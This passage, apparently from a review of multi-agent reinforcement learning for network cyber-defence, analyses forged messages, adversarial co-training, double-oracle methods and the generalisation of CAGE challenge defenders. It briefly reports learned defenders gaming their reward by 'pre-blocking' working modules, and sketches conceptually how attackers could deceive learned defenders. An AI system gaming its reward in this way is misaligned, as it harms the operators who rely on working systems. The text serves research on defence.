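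A captured network defender could abandon its subnet in the same way, and checking its messages would not restore the lost protection. The team could exclude the captured member and assign its subnet to another defender, if the design allows. However, Liu and colleagues warn that an agent may behave oddly because of its limited view rather than an attack. Exclusion would also give an attacker a reason to frame a healthy defender, because the team would then remove it.

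### Repairing suspicious messages

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied a captured agent that acts normally but sends false messages. A neural network trained with PPO chooses how to change each message. It is rewarded when the team does badly and penalised for straying far from the original message. In a predator game with three agents, the learned changes lowered the team's return by 40 per cent in one version and 33 per cent in another, while random changes had little effect.

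Their defence is a two-part filter. A detector estimates the probability that a message is malicious, and a reconstructor replaces flagged messages with estimates of the originals. The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, which it learns to leave unchanged, so false alarms do little harm. In the easier version of a traffic-junction game, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, and the filter raised it to 96.4 per cent. Disabling either part made the filter much less effective.

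Training the filter requires knowing which messages the attacker changed and what they said before. As with attack labels, a simulator can supply both, but a company would rarely have them. The filter also examines each message separately, without comparing it with the receiver's own observations, so it has to find signs of tampering in the message itself. This may work when messages are long lists of numbers and the attacker's changes produce unusual combinations. With Contractor and colleagues' one-bit messages, a forged 1 is identical to an honest 1, so the filter would have to treat every 1 the same way.

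The filter also failed against an attacker that adapted to it. When Xue and colleagues kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker, the team's return in the two predator games fell again, by about 30 and 20 per cent. They therefore treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the team loses. The objective has the same form as the worst-case objective for observations, except that the attacker alters messages instead of sensor readings.

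The training extends double oracle, the method used to retrain the alert-queue defender in *Two Can Play That Game*. It keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, and plays every attacker against every filter. It uses these results to calculate the best mixture of attackers and the best mixture of filters. It then trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers, adds both to the collections and repeats. The final defence is a mixture of filters, which is harder to exploit than a single filter.

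With one malicious agent, this improved the expected return by 2 to 11 per cent over a single filter in all six tasks. The gains are modest and, as with the alert-queue defender, apply only to the kinds of attacker that the training can produce. Xue and colleagues also assume that malicious agents do not communicate or cooperate, and when they tested two malicious agents in teams of four, each attacked independently. An intruder that had captured two network defenders would have good reason to make their false messages consistent.

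### Three votes and a shared source

A team can also compare reports instead of judging each one alone. Suppose three defenders vote on whether to isolate a server, and two votes are enough. The first watches the server's alerts, and the other two look for suspicious connections from it into their subnets. Each defender votes to isolate the server 90 per cent of the time when it is compromised and 5 per cent of the time when it is clean, and their errors are independent.

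With three honest votes, the chance of isolating a clean server is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. The same calculation gives a 97.2 per cent chance of isolating a compromised one. The vote is therefore more accurate than any single defender.

An attacker who captures one defender and makes it vote wrongly every time can do considerable harm, but cannot decide the outcome alone. The team isolates a clean server if at least one of the two honest defenders also votes wrongly, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. It isolates a compromised server only if both honest defenders vote to do so, which has a probability of 0.9², or 81 per cent.

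In another version of the example, the attacker controls a traffic sensor that the second and third defenders both rely on, without capturing any defender. If the sensor reports an attack from a clean server, these two defenders honestly vote to isolate it, and the first defender's vote makes no difference.

| Situation | Chance of isolating a clean server | Chance of isolating a compromised server |
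|---|---|---|
| Three independent, honest votes | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| One false vote | 9.8% | 81% |
| Two votes from one shared sensor, no tampering | 5% | 90% |
| Two votes from one shared sensor, forged readings | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows that the shared sensor makes the vote less accurate even without an attacker. The two votes based on it always agree, so the result is whatever the sensor reports, and the team loses the benefit of having three members.

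If all three votes were required to isolate a server, the forged sensor could not cause a clean server to be isolated without the first defender's agreement. But any captured defender could then protect a compromised server by voting no. With a simple majority, a team needs at least 2f + 1 independent sources, not just 2f + 1 defenders, to withstand f false sources, and the remaining sources must still be right.

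The same problem arises when defenders pass on each other's warnings. A drone might hear five neighbours repeat a single whistle. The protocol's extra bit marks repeated whistles, so a voting rule could count the original only once, but a dishonest sender can set that bit to either value. Xue and colleagues' assumption that malicious agents don't cooperate fails in a similar way, because two honest defenders that repeat the same forged reading agree as closely as two colluding attackers.

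### Forged messages that target a truck convoy

*Towards autonomous cyber-defence* (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, 2024) describes a multi-agent defence experiment in which forged messages deceive the protected system rather than the defenders. The experiment simulates a military convoy in which an automated truck follows a manned one. The modules in each truck publish messages on a shared data network, and an insider hijacks one, such as the media module, to publish false GPS positions. The navigation module accepts them, so the lead truck drives off course and the automated truck follows.

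The defence system, Co-Decyber, gives each agent one type of response, such as disconnecting a module, cutting off its power or resetting the navigation. In the more realistic version of the scenario, the team has to cut off the source of the false messages and then reset the navigation. The reset is needed because the navigation module rejects positions that are too far from its current estimate. Once the forged messages have shifted that estimate, the module may reject the true positions as well.

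Cheah and colleagues tested a pair of agents, one for disconnecting modules and one for resetting the navigation, on attacks from three modules. The pair earned the maximum reward when the attack came from the media module or one of the two GPS modules. When it came from the other GPS module, the agent responsible for disconnecting modules disconnected a distance sensor instead, and the reward was zero.

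The learned policies were simpler than these results suggest. The second agent reset the navigation regardless of what it observed. The first disconnected the media module even when nobody had reported an attack, so an attack from that module could not succeed. Cheah and colleagues found that all their agents learned this kind of "pre-blocking" early in training. The reward encouraged it, because it depended on whether the trucks arrived on time with their cargo and included no penalty for disconnecting a working module. The researchers plan to add such a penalty.

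The defenders' alerts came from a scripted detection system, and Cheah and colleagues varied how late the alerts arrived but did not let the attacker forge them. They argue that spreading the defence across many modules makes it robust, because an attacker would have to disable many agents to defeat it. But all the agents rely on the same detection system. If the access rules let a hijacked module publish alerts as well as GPS positions, one false alert about the GPS module that the pair had defended correctly would make the first agent disconnect it while it was working normally.

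## Training defenders against attackers that learn

An attacker that learned from experience would soon stop using the media module in Cheah and colleagues' convoy, because the defenders disconnected it every time. Scripted attackers never adapt this way. According to *Beyond CAGE*, the attacker in the second CAGE challenge follows one of three built-in strategies, so a defender can score well just by learning them. The alternative is to train the attacker too, so that it keeps looking for weaknesses in the current defenders. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) recommended that researchers determine whether defenders need such an opponent.

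### Eight subsystems, a coordinator and an attacker

In *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Alqithami (2025) trained a team of defenders and an attacker together. The system, HAMARL, protects a simulated factory with eight subsystems, each with its own industrial controller. The factory has 64 sensors for quantities such as temperature, vibration and flow. The simulator extends the CyberBattleSim toolkit, and all the data are synthetic.

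Each subsystem has a local defender, which receives 12 processed sensor readings and five network measurements, such as packet loss. It can raise an alert, quarantine the subsystem, patch it or do nothing. A global coordinator receives 32 numbers that summarise the local defenders' internal states. It can isolate part of the network, roll out patches across subsystems, reset a node or do nothing. The attacker can scan the network, move to another machine, flood the network with traffic, or tamper with a subsystem's sensor or control data.

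A local defender gains 1 for a correct detection, loses 0.2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for a miss. The coordinator loses 0.1 for each compromised subsystem and 0.01 per unit of downtime, and gains 0.2 per unit of uptime. The attacker's reward increases with the number of subsystems it holds and how long it holds them. Because the agents have different rewards, this is a Markov game and not a Dec-POMDP.

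Training runs for 1,000 episodes and repeats the following steps:

1. The attacker and the local defenders each choose an action from their own partial view, and the coordinator chooses one from its summary.
2. The simulator applies the actions and returns new observations and rewards.
3. PPO updates each agent's policy, treating the other agents' policies as fixed.
4. The next batch of episodes starts with the updated policies, so every agent now faces slightly different opponents or team-mates.

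The algorithm scores how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted by taking a weighted sum of prediction errors. The error at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the critic's value estimate. The action's score is δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so an error ten steps after the action has about 54 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

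### No measurable gain from the coordinator

Alqithami compared HAMARL with a rule-based detector and a flat team, which has no coordinator. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Rewards can be positive here, and a higher return is better.

| Measure | Rule-based detector | Flat team | HAMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 281 | 1,423 | 1,405 |
| Precision | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
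| False alarm rate | 50.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy | 50.8% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| Mean time to detection | 99 | 500 | 500 |

HAMARL and the flat team perform practically the same, although the paper's abstract claims that HAMARL substantially outperforms traditional multi-agent methods. With eight defenders, HAMARL took almost three times as long to train. Both are much more accurate than the rule-based detector, but that detector's accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve. The paper also mentions detection rates above 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.70.

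The detection times are difficult to interpret because they have no stated unit and exclude attacks that a method missed. The recorded times were five times longer for the learned defenders than for the rules. However, they were within 1 per cent of 500 in all six runs with learned defenders, so they may reflect the length of the test more than the speed of detection.

Alqithami (2024), another version of the paper with the same title, published in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium, reports much better results on what appears to be the same testbed. In that version, HAMARL has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the flat team, and takes less than half as long to detect attacks. Neither version explains the discrepancy. The figures in the table deserve more weight because Alqithami published them separately for each seed.

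Neither set of results isolates the effect of the learning attacker, because neither version includes a comparison with the same hierarchy of defenders trained against a scripted attacker. Alqithami also describes a single-agent baseline but gives no results for it. Both versions describe tests on attacks absent from training, but neither reports separate figures for them, so the published scores could come entirely from attacks like those seen in training.

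### Going round in circles

The symposium version describes training in which the attacker and defenders take turns, with the attacker refining its strategy and the defenders adapting to it. This process can continue indefinitely without producing a good defender. Suppose there are two defender policies, A and B, and two attackers, one fast and one stealthy. The numbers are the defender's losses.

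| | Fast attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 10 | 60 |
| Defender B | 50 | 20 |

Training starts with defender A against the fast attacker, with a loss of 10. The attacker learns to be stealthy, which raises the loss to 60. The defender then switches to B, which lowers it to 20. The attacker goes back to being fast, which raises it to 50, and the defender goes back to A, returning both sides to where they started.

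A developer who tests the defender at the end of its own turn will always see a loss of 10 or 20, but an attacker that adapts after deployment will inflict 50 or 60. The test loss is low because the defender has just been fitted to its latest opponent, and retraining a neural network tends to overwrite what it learned about earlier opponents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* describes a similar problem, in which existing adversarial training methods often overfit to the way an adversary manipulates observations. It proposes a partly random adversary that trains alongside the main agent.

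Alqithami offers a proof that HAMARL's training settles at a local equilibrium, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own policy. The proof requires the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to shrink towards zero. Alqithami used a rate of 0.0001 in the experiments and does not mention a schedule for reducing it. Even with smaller updates, two policies that each follow their own best direction can circle an equilibrium without approaching it.

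### Keeping both defenders

The cycle in the example arises because each update discards the previous defender. If the developer instead keeps both defenders, A and B, and picks one at random for each episode, using A with probability p, the expected loss is 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p against the fast attacker and 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p against the stealthy one. These are equal at p = 0.375, where the expected loss is 35 against either attacker. The worst-case loss for B, the best single policy, is 50.

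The attacker can mix too. If it is fast half the time and stealthy the other half, each defender loses 35 on average, so the defender cannot do better by changing its mixture. This pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

The benefit depends on keeping the choice secret. If the attacker can tell which policy is active, perhaps by setting off a few harmless alerts and watching the response, it can inflict a loss of 60 when A is active and 50 when B is. The expected loss is then 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 50 = 53.75, which is worse than using B all the time.

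Choosing between policies at random is harder for a team, because its members may end up using policies that never trained together. If each of five defenders picks A or B independently with these probabilities, all five make the same choice in only about 10 per cent of episodes. The defenders could share one random choice instead, but then an attacker who captures any of them learns what the others are using.

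A defender can also choose its policy based on what it observes. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* combines specialised defenders under a controller and reports that the combination outperformed each defender alone. In the example, a controller that always recognised the attacker would lose only 10 or 20. But it would have to rely on alerts to do so, and a stealthy attacker that made itself look fast at the start could cause it to choose A.

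### Adding one best response at a time

Real policies are too numerous to list in a table. The double-oracle method, which Xue and colleagues used for message filters, builds the table gradually and, as *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) explains, needs only a way to find each side's best response. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. Start with defender A and the fast attacker, for a loss of 10.
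2. Find the best response to each. The stealthy attacker does most damage to A, so it joins the table. A is already the better defender against the fast attacker.
3. Solve the game with A against both attackers. The attacker chooses to be stealthy, and the loss is 60.
4. Find best responses again. B loses only 20 to the stealthy attacker, so it joins the table.
5. Solve the game with all four policies, which gives the mixture with an expected loss of 35.
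6. Look for a new attacker that costs this mixture more than 35, and for a new defender that loses less than 35 to the attacker's mixture. Stop if neither exists.

Unlike training in turns, this method keeps the fast attacker in the table after the stealthy one appears, so a new defender is penalized if it defends poorly against the fast one. Exploitability measures how much a best response could still gain against the current solution, and it is zero at an exact equilibrium.

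*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) was an early application of the method to cyber-defence. It models a defender that keeps changing the configuration of its systems, and it uses deep Q-learning to find best responses. The method is certain to reach an equilibrium if both sides have a finite number of policies and the best responses are exact. According to *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), finding an exact best response in a large simulated network is intractable, so researchers use whatever policy reinforcement learning finds. A more damaging attacker may therefore exist even if training doesn't find one.

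The search is especially hard when one action can involve many machines. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulator for attacker and defender games, an agent can act on any subset of the devices at each step, and 50 devices have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. The paper's method starts from a candidate action, changes one part at a time, and keeps the versions with the highest learned value estimates.

Computation is the other obstacle. With one initial policy on each side, ten rounds that each add an attacker and a defender require 20 training runs and produce 121 pairings. Each pairing needs enough episodes for a reliable average. If every run took two million steps, as the final training stage of Meijer's attacker did, training alone would take 40 million steps.

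Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, tried to speed up training with potential-based reward shaping. This technique adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ scores how promising a state is, so the agent gets earlier feedback on its progress. If Φ is zero at the end of an episode, the added terms change the total discounted reward only by a constant that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

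Palmer and colleagues also extended the double-oracle method to use several learning algorithms for each side's best responses. This makes the search less limited by what a single algorithm fails to find and lets researchers compare existing defenders within one game. Frazer-Nash (2024), an engineering consultancy, describes what appears to be the same approach, developed by BAE Systems and tested in the simulator PrimAITE. The game's solution determined how often to use each defender, and the resulting mixture was less exploitable.

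### A red team that does not attack

The "Red-Team" agent in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2026, is a second defender, although the title suggests a system like HAMARL. The "Blue-Team" policy earns rewards mainly for stopping threats, while the Red-Team policy earns them for opposing disruptive actions that lack enough evidence. The two examine the same situation and agree on one response, so in practice they form a single defender with an internal check.

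Before either policy acts, the system learns a graph of cause and effect from past logs. It uses the graph to restrict which responses may follow each stage of an investigation. For example, after a first alert, the defender must collect evidence before it can declare the threat resolved. The system also scores how much the two policies disagree and passes the decision to a person when the score is too high.

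The researchers tested the system on CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. The system detected 96.1 per cent of attacks. Its false positive rate was 1.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other detectors. The researchers also tested the system with each part removed in turn.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.961 | 1.8% |
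| Without the causal graph | 0.959 | 59.4% |
| Without the cautious policy | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-seeking policy | 0.972 | 25.1% |

The causal graph appears to matter most. The last two rows are puzzling because the cautious policy alone raised more false alarms and caught more attacks than the threat-seeking policy alone, the opposite of what their rewards should have produced. Agreement between the two seems to help, but the explanation that one policy restrains the other doesn't fit these figures well.

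The published precision, recall and false positive rates imply that about 85 per cent of the test records were attacks. On Axelsson's network, where attacks are far rarer, a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent would mean about 18,000 false alerts a day.

Unlike most work on detection, the paper specifies an attacker, called Shadow-Jitter, that manipulates the defender's readings. It can change a limited share of the telemetry channels by a limited amount, delay readings for a limited time and contaminate a limited share of the historical logs. However, no results table gives the system's performance at any strength of manipulation, and the cautious policy never learns to carry one out. The two policies also receive the same processed readings and have the same network design, so a forged reading could mislead both. They would then agree, and the disagreement score would not trigger an alert.

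An attacker might also try to cause disagreement. The researchers suggest limiting how many cases each analyst receives in a given period and deferring the less serious ones. An attacker who could generate enough ambiguous cases might use up that limit and delay review of its real activity, if the system rated that activity as low risk.

### What the simulated attacker cannot do

HAMARL defines a team as resilient at level (ε, δ) if the average share of compromised subsystems stays at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, against any attacker policy that the game allows. The guarantee doesn't cover actions missing from the game, which is a limit of this kind of training. Alqithami doesn't report ε or δ for the trained team. A separate theorem states only that the long-run share is below 1, which would be true even if seven of the eight subsystems were always compromised.

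HAMARL's attacker can tamper with sensor data, so the defenders may well have encountered false readings during training. How well they learned to handle them is unknown, because the results do not separate tampering from scans, floods and other attacks. Alqithami also does not state a limit on how many readings the attacker can alter, or by how much. The attacker cannot change the summaries that local defenders send to the coordinator, so false messages remain untested.

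The attacker's reward also limits what it learns. HAMARL's attacker earns nothing for a false alarm, so it has no direct reason to learn to cause one. It might do so if false alarms helped it hold more subsystems, but an intruder who only wanted to halt production would try to cause them even if they didn't. The local defenders also lose little reward for a false alarm. If correctly ignoring harmless activity earns nothing, raising an alarm has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 11. A policy trained on these rewards could be easy to provoke into false alarms.

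The earlier example shows how a missing action can make a solution misleading. Suppose a third attacker can forge alerts, causing a loss of 70 against defender A and 30 against defender B. If the simulator does not include forgery, the double-oracle method stops at the mixture with an expected loss of 35 and calculates an exploitability of zero, and more training rounds would not reveal the problem. Against the forger, that mixture has an expected loss of 0.375 × 70 + 0.625 × 30 = 45. With forgery in the simulator, the method would use A only 25 per cent of the time, which limits the expected loss to 40 against any of the three attackers.

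A useful test would be to freeze the trained defenders and train a new attacker against them, as Meijer did, but give the attacker an extra action, such as forging an alert on a clean host. Comparing the results with and without that action would show how much of the defenders' robustness depended on the original rules. Neither HAMARL nor the April 2026 system has been tested this way. Xue and colleagues let their attacker send false messages, but in general games, not network defence.

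A defender trained against a simulated attacker that can forge alerts without limit would learn to ignore all alerts. The developer therefore has to decide which sensors an intruder could plausibly control and how many readings it could falsify.

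## Defenders on unfamiliar networks and against unfamiliar attackers

A simulator's designers also fix the network's layout and the attacker's behavior, but a deployed defender will face other networks and attackers. Several teams have tested how learned defenders handle these changes. Their tests show how a policy behaves outside its training conditions, which is where a spoofer tries to push it, although none of the tests involves forged readings.

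### A specialist for each attacker

One way to handle several kinds of attacker is to train a specialist defender against each and add a controller that picks between them. The design in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* won the first CAGE challenge, which had a single defender. It used one specialist trained against the direct B-line attacker and another trained against the more exploratory Meander, and a learned controller chose between them at every step. Its average score over the two attackers was −8.43, almost the same as that of a version given the attacker's identity (−8.41). The better specialist averaged −22.79 on its own. Picking specialists at random gave −37.6, worse than using either one throughout, so the two seem to work badly in alternation.

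In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) refined this design for CAGE Challenge 2, again with one defender. B-line repeats nearly the same path every time, so a policy can easily overfit to it. To reduce this risk, they gave the specialist against B-line an extra reward in training for trying actions with uncertain outcomes. They built two versions of that specialist, one with four bits of input per host and one with two numbers per host. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

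| Specialist | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |
| Trained against B-line, four bits per host | −14.43 | −145.26 |
| Trained against B-line, two numbers per host | −12.95 | −269.64 |

The specialist that did best against its own attacker did worst against the other one, so performance depends heavily on the controller identifying the attacker correctly. In the first four steps, the original learned controller identified B-line 76.8 per cent of the time and never identified Meander. Foley and colleagues replaced it with controllers that decide once, at the fourth step. One uses a hand-written rule that classifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts within four steps, and treats anything else as B-line or an ordinary user. The other keeps a separate estimate, for each four-step sequence of observations, of which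 answer tends to be right. Both identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes.

This perfect record improved the score less than one might expect. With the two-number specialist, the controller that learned from sequences scored −13.00 against B-line and −17.56 against Meander, compared with −13.14 and −21.21 for the original controller with the same pair of specialists. The original controller chose again at every step, so a wrong choice may have done little damage before the next one.

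### Passing for another attacker

A controller that decides so early looks easy to mislead. An attacker could scan one host, wait until the fifth step and then explore the network as Meander does. Foley and colleagues' rule would classify it as B-line and keep the wrong specialist defending the network for the remaining 96 steps. They did not test such an attacker, so this is an inference from the rule.

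Their scores show roughly how many points are lost by using the wrong specialist. Against Meander, the two-number specialist loses about 252 points more than the right one. Against B-line, the Meander specialist loses only about 12 more than the right one. A defender that always used the Meander specialist would lose those 12 points against B-line, but nobody could trick it into switching. If the two attackers are equally common, the controller does worse than this defender once it mistakes Meander for B-line in more than about 1 in 21 Meander episodes.

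King, Bowman and Huang (2025) come closest to a test in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They slowed both attackers by giving them a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on each turn, then ran them against the winner of CAGE Challenge 2, a Cardiff University entry that also used a hand-written rule to choose between specialists. Against the slowed Meander, the rule selected the B-line specialist, and in the worst case the defender's score became 1,982 per cent worse. If that is relative to Cardiff's usual −16.60 over 100 steps, the return was about −346.

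The test shows that a small change in behaviour can bring in the wrong specialist. Deliberate imitation remains untested, because the slow attacker only paused at random. An attacker that tried to cause this mistake would probably find it at least as easy as one that caused it by accident.

### Renamed hosts and one unseen attacker

Cardiff's winning score was −54.57, the sum of its average returns against each attacker at three episode lengths. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* sorted the entries into single policies, hierarchies, ensembles and methods without deep reinforcement learning, and judged the hierarchies the most capable. But an ensemble from researchers at Apple took second place, ahead of three entries from Foley's team. The Apple researchers describe their six defenders in *Beyond CAGE*.

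All six defenders used PPO. The simplest was a single policy that trained against each attacker in half of its episodes. Two used transfer learning, training one policy on a series of set-ups with different attackers and episode lengths, and one of these also learned a compact representation of the actions. Another used one policy to choose the action and a second to choose the host. The last two were ensembles, in which policies trained on different mixtures of attackers voted on every action. The smaller had seven members, and the larger combined five ensembles with 37 models in all.

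The Apple team then tested the defenders, without retraining, on three altered networks. In the first, four user machines swapped names; in the second, two enterprise servers did; and the third added routes from user machines to enterprise servers. The swaps only relabel the same network, although they change the operating system behind each name. The team also tested the defenders against an unseen attacker, RandomMeander, on the original network. The final column shows how much more each defender lost to RandomMeander than to Meander over 100 steps.

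| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes | Change in loss, unseen attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ensemble | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 | +38% |
| Smaller ensemble | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 | +33% |
| Transfer learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 | +35% |
| Transfer learning, compact actions | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 | +11% |
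| Single policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 | +65% |
| Separate action and host policies | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 | −27% |

(The published total for the larger ensemble with swapped user machines is −166.2, but its six parts add up to −140.9, the figure used here.)

Swapping names did far more harm than adding routes. Each host has a fixed position in the defender's input, so the policy learns facts about particular hosts during training, such as which decoy suits which server. After a swap, it applies those facts to the wrong machine, and its decoys no longer match the operating system. Ensemble voting did not help, presumably because every member had learned the same fixed positions. An intruder who could swap two entries in the defender's host inventory might cause the same failure without forging an alert.

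Unlike Meander, RandomMeander may attack machines it has already compromised, which wastes turns when it still holds them. A simple defender that only restores hosts did better against it than against Meander, but five of the six learned defenders did worse. RandomMeander also returns to machines that a defender has cleaned, which the learned defenders had not encountered in training. The losses were small in absolute terms, about 15 points for the single policy and 7 or less for the other four, but they came from an attacker that was less efficient than Meander and was not designed to exploit these defenders.

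### Training on a range of tasks

The obvious remedy for a policy that overfits to one network and two attackers is to train it on more networks and more attackers. Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) did this with a single defender in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*. Their work built on FARLAND, where the idea of training network defenders on varied tasks originated.

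A task consists of a network, its users, an attacker and a goal for the defender. Between tasks, the program varies the number of hosts and subnets, the number of machines compromised at the start, and how long the defender has to hold out. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or flood the network with traffic. It may also depart from its usual behaviour by changing its timing or mixing in actions that resemble ordinary use. The defender has one of 43 goals. The easiest is to take any action when there is an attack, and one of the hardest is to trick the attacker into compromising a fake target while disturbing users as little as possible.

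The reward has to be comparable across all these tasks. At the end of an episode, the defender earns e^(−x²)/2, where x measures side effects such as unnecessary actions and failed connections, plus 0.5 if it met the goal. A success with x = 0.5 therefore earns about 0.89. Any success earns more than 0.5, which is the most a failure can earn.

The defender's set of actions also has to stay the same as the network grows. A network of 200 hosts offers about 3,000 possible actions, and learning stalled when the defender had to name the target host itself. It therefore picks from a short list of general actions, such as isolating whichever host the intrusion detector has flagged, and a fixed function fills in the target. A spoofer who can get the detector to flag a healthy host can then choose the target of the isolation, whatever the policy has learned about when to isolate. Molina-Markham and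 colleagues did not test this attack.

The program adjusts task difficulty to the defender's progress. Each setting starts with a narrow range, from which the program draws tasks. The program raises the upper limits when the average score reaches a threshold and lowers them when the score falls too low. Easy tasks stay in the mixture, which probably helps the defender retain what it has learned. Molina-Markham and colleagues compared this schedule with two others. Drawing tasks uniformly from the full range gave the defender mostly tasks of medium difficulty. Changing one setting slightly at a time, in no particular direction, led to higher average rewards but rarely reached the hardest tasks. With the same amount of training, the defender mastered larger networks under the difficulty-based schedule than under either alternative.

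The main test of generalisation used a 200-host network and a flooding attack from a single machine. The defender with varied training had never met this attack, yet after 5 million steps it was better at stopping it than the defender with fixed training, which had trained only on that attack. The paper charts this gain but gives no numbers for it. However, the defender with fixed training kept the network's services running better when there was no attack.

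Some of the gain may come from the gradual increase in difficulty rather than from variety. The defender with fixed training faced the full difficulty from the start, so it may have learned more slowly. Training a defender on the flooding attack alone, with the same gradual schedule, would separate the two effects.

In another comparison, an attacker stealing data gradually mixed in more user-like actions. During training, the defender performed about as well as one facing the plain attack. In the earlier FARLAND experiment, a defender that met a disguised attacker from the start failed to learn a suitable policy, so raising the difficulty gradually may help. But the attacker drew its user-like actions from a probability distribution and did not search for ones that would confuse this particular defender.

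### The network as a graph

King and colleagues handled renamed hosts by redesigning the policy. Their defender, which Rice and colleagues call KEEP, receives the network as a graph. Hosts, subnets, files and open connections are nodes, and links join those that belong together. The defender's actions are edits to this graph. Restoring a host removes its links to its open ports and marks it as clean. Placing a decoy adds a port, and blocking traffic deletes the link between two subnets.

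In each layer of a graph neural network, every node averages its own numbers with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a small neural network that all nodes share. In a line of three hosts, A–B–C, with an alert only on A, the averages after one layer are 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C (ignoring the learned weights). After the second layer, C has 1/6, which reflects the alert two links away. Swapping the names of A and C swaps their numbers and changes nothing else.

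The policy uses each host's final numbers to score every action on that host, then turns all the scores into probabilities. An extra host adds more scores, so the defender needs no retraining. KEEP also attaches a summary of the whole network to each host's numbers, so it can compare actions on different hosts. For comparison, King and colleagues built a version that processes the same graph but then lists the hosts in a fixed order, as older defenders do.

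King and colleagues first trained KEEP's design on one random network of 40 hosts in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, and tested it on 50 new ones. It scored 0.996, where 1 means the attacker never compromised a host. Two earlier methods scored 0.17 and 0.20, and the fixed-order version scored −0.10. When both training and testing used smaller networks, KEEP's design scored 0.82 with 10 hosts and 0.56 with 20. They suggest a larger training network provides more varied experience.

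On the original network in CAGE Challenge 2, the same design scored −60.14, a little worse than Cardiff. When King and colleagues shuffled the order of all the hosts, the design's score changed by less than 2 per cent, while the fixed-order version's score fell to −1,951, about as bad as acting at random. Adding or removing a single host made little difference, but adding eight user machines to the original 13 hosts caused difficulty.

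However, the test with slowed attackers used the fixed-order version, which failed when the hosts were shuffled. That version maintained its score against the slow Meander and improved against the slow B-line. King and colleagues therefore showed that one version tolerated new networks and another tolerated slower attackers, but did not report both results for the same defender.

CAGE Challenge 4 also provides evidence on teams of defenders. Each subnet has between 1 and 6 servers and between 3 and 10 user machines, and these numbers are redrawn every episode, so defenders can't rely on a fixed list of hosts. King and colleagues trained five copies of KEEP independently, one for each defender. The team came fifth overall and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. Its messages use one bit per subnet to report a compromise and another to confirm that a message is present.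 A defender can therefore distinguish a team-mate with nothing to report from one whose messages are jammed, which Contractor and colleagues' defenders could not do, but it still can't distinguish a forged message from a genuine one.

KEEP may have learned to handle these varied networks from very little variety in training. Rice and colleagues found that its released training code starts all 25 parallel copies of the simulator from the same seed, so in each run the agent trains on only one randomly drawn network. On the one seed they tried, training on fresh layouts lagged at first but finished 70.4 points ahead of training on a single layout. This is only weak evidence for varied training, because three runs of one training recipe with different seeds finished as much as 126.7 points apart.

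A spoofer can also exploit the graph. In the example with three hosts, a false alert on A would change the numbers for B and C as well. In the CAGE simulators, observed network activity adds links to the graph, so an intruder can change the defender's input by opening connections, even though every added link is accurate. King and colleagues did not test for this indirect manipulation.

### Random variation and chosen variation

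All these experiments measure average performance. Testing a policy π on randomly drawn networks or attackers estimates the mean of J(π, c), its return under conditions c. When an opponent can choose c, what matters is the lowest J(π, c) within the opponent's reach, which can be very low even when the mean is high.

Suppose a defender copes with all but 1 in 1,000 of the ways an attacker might behave. A test of 500 random episodes would miss the weakness about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). An attacker that tried 20,000 variations, roughly the number of episodes Meijer's attacker trained for, would find it about 20 times on average and could then exploit it in every attack.

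How much this matters depends on whether the intruder controls the conditions. An intruder has little control over how many servers a company owns, so King and colleagues' results on new networks are useful evidence about deployment. But it has complete control over its own timing, the order of its moves and the harmless activity it adds, which RandomMeander, the slowed attackers and FARLAND's disguises varied only at random. For false readings, Han and colleagues found that deliberately chosen errors did more damage than random ones.

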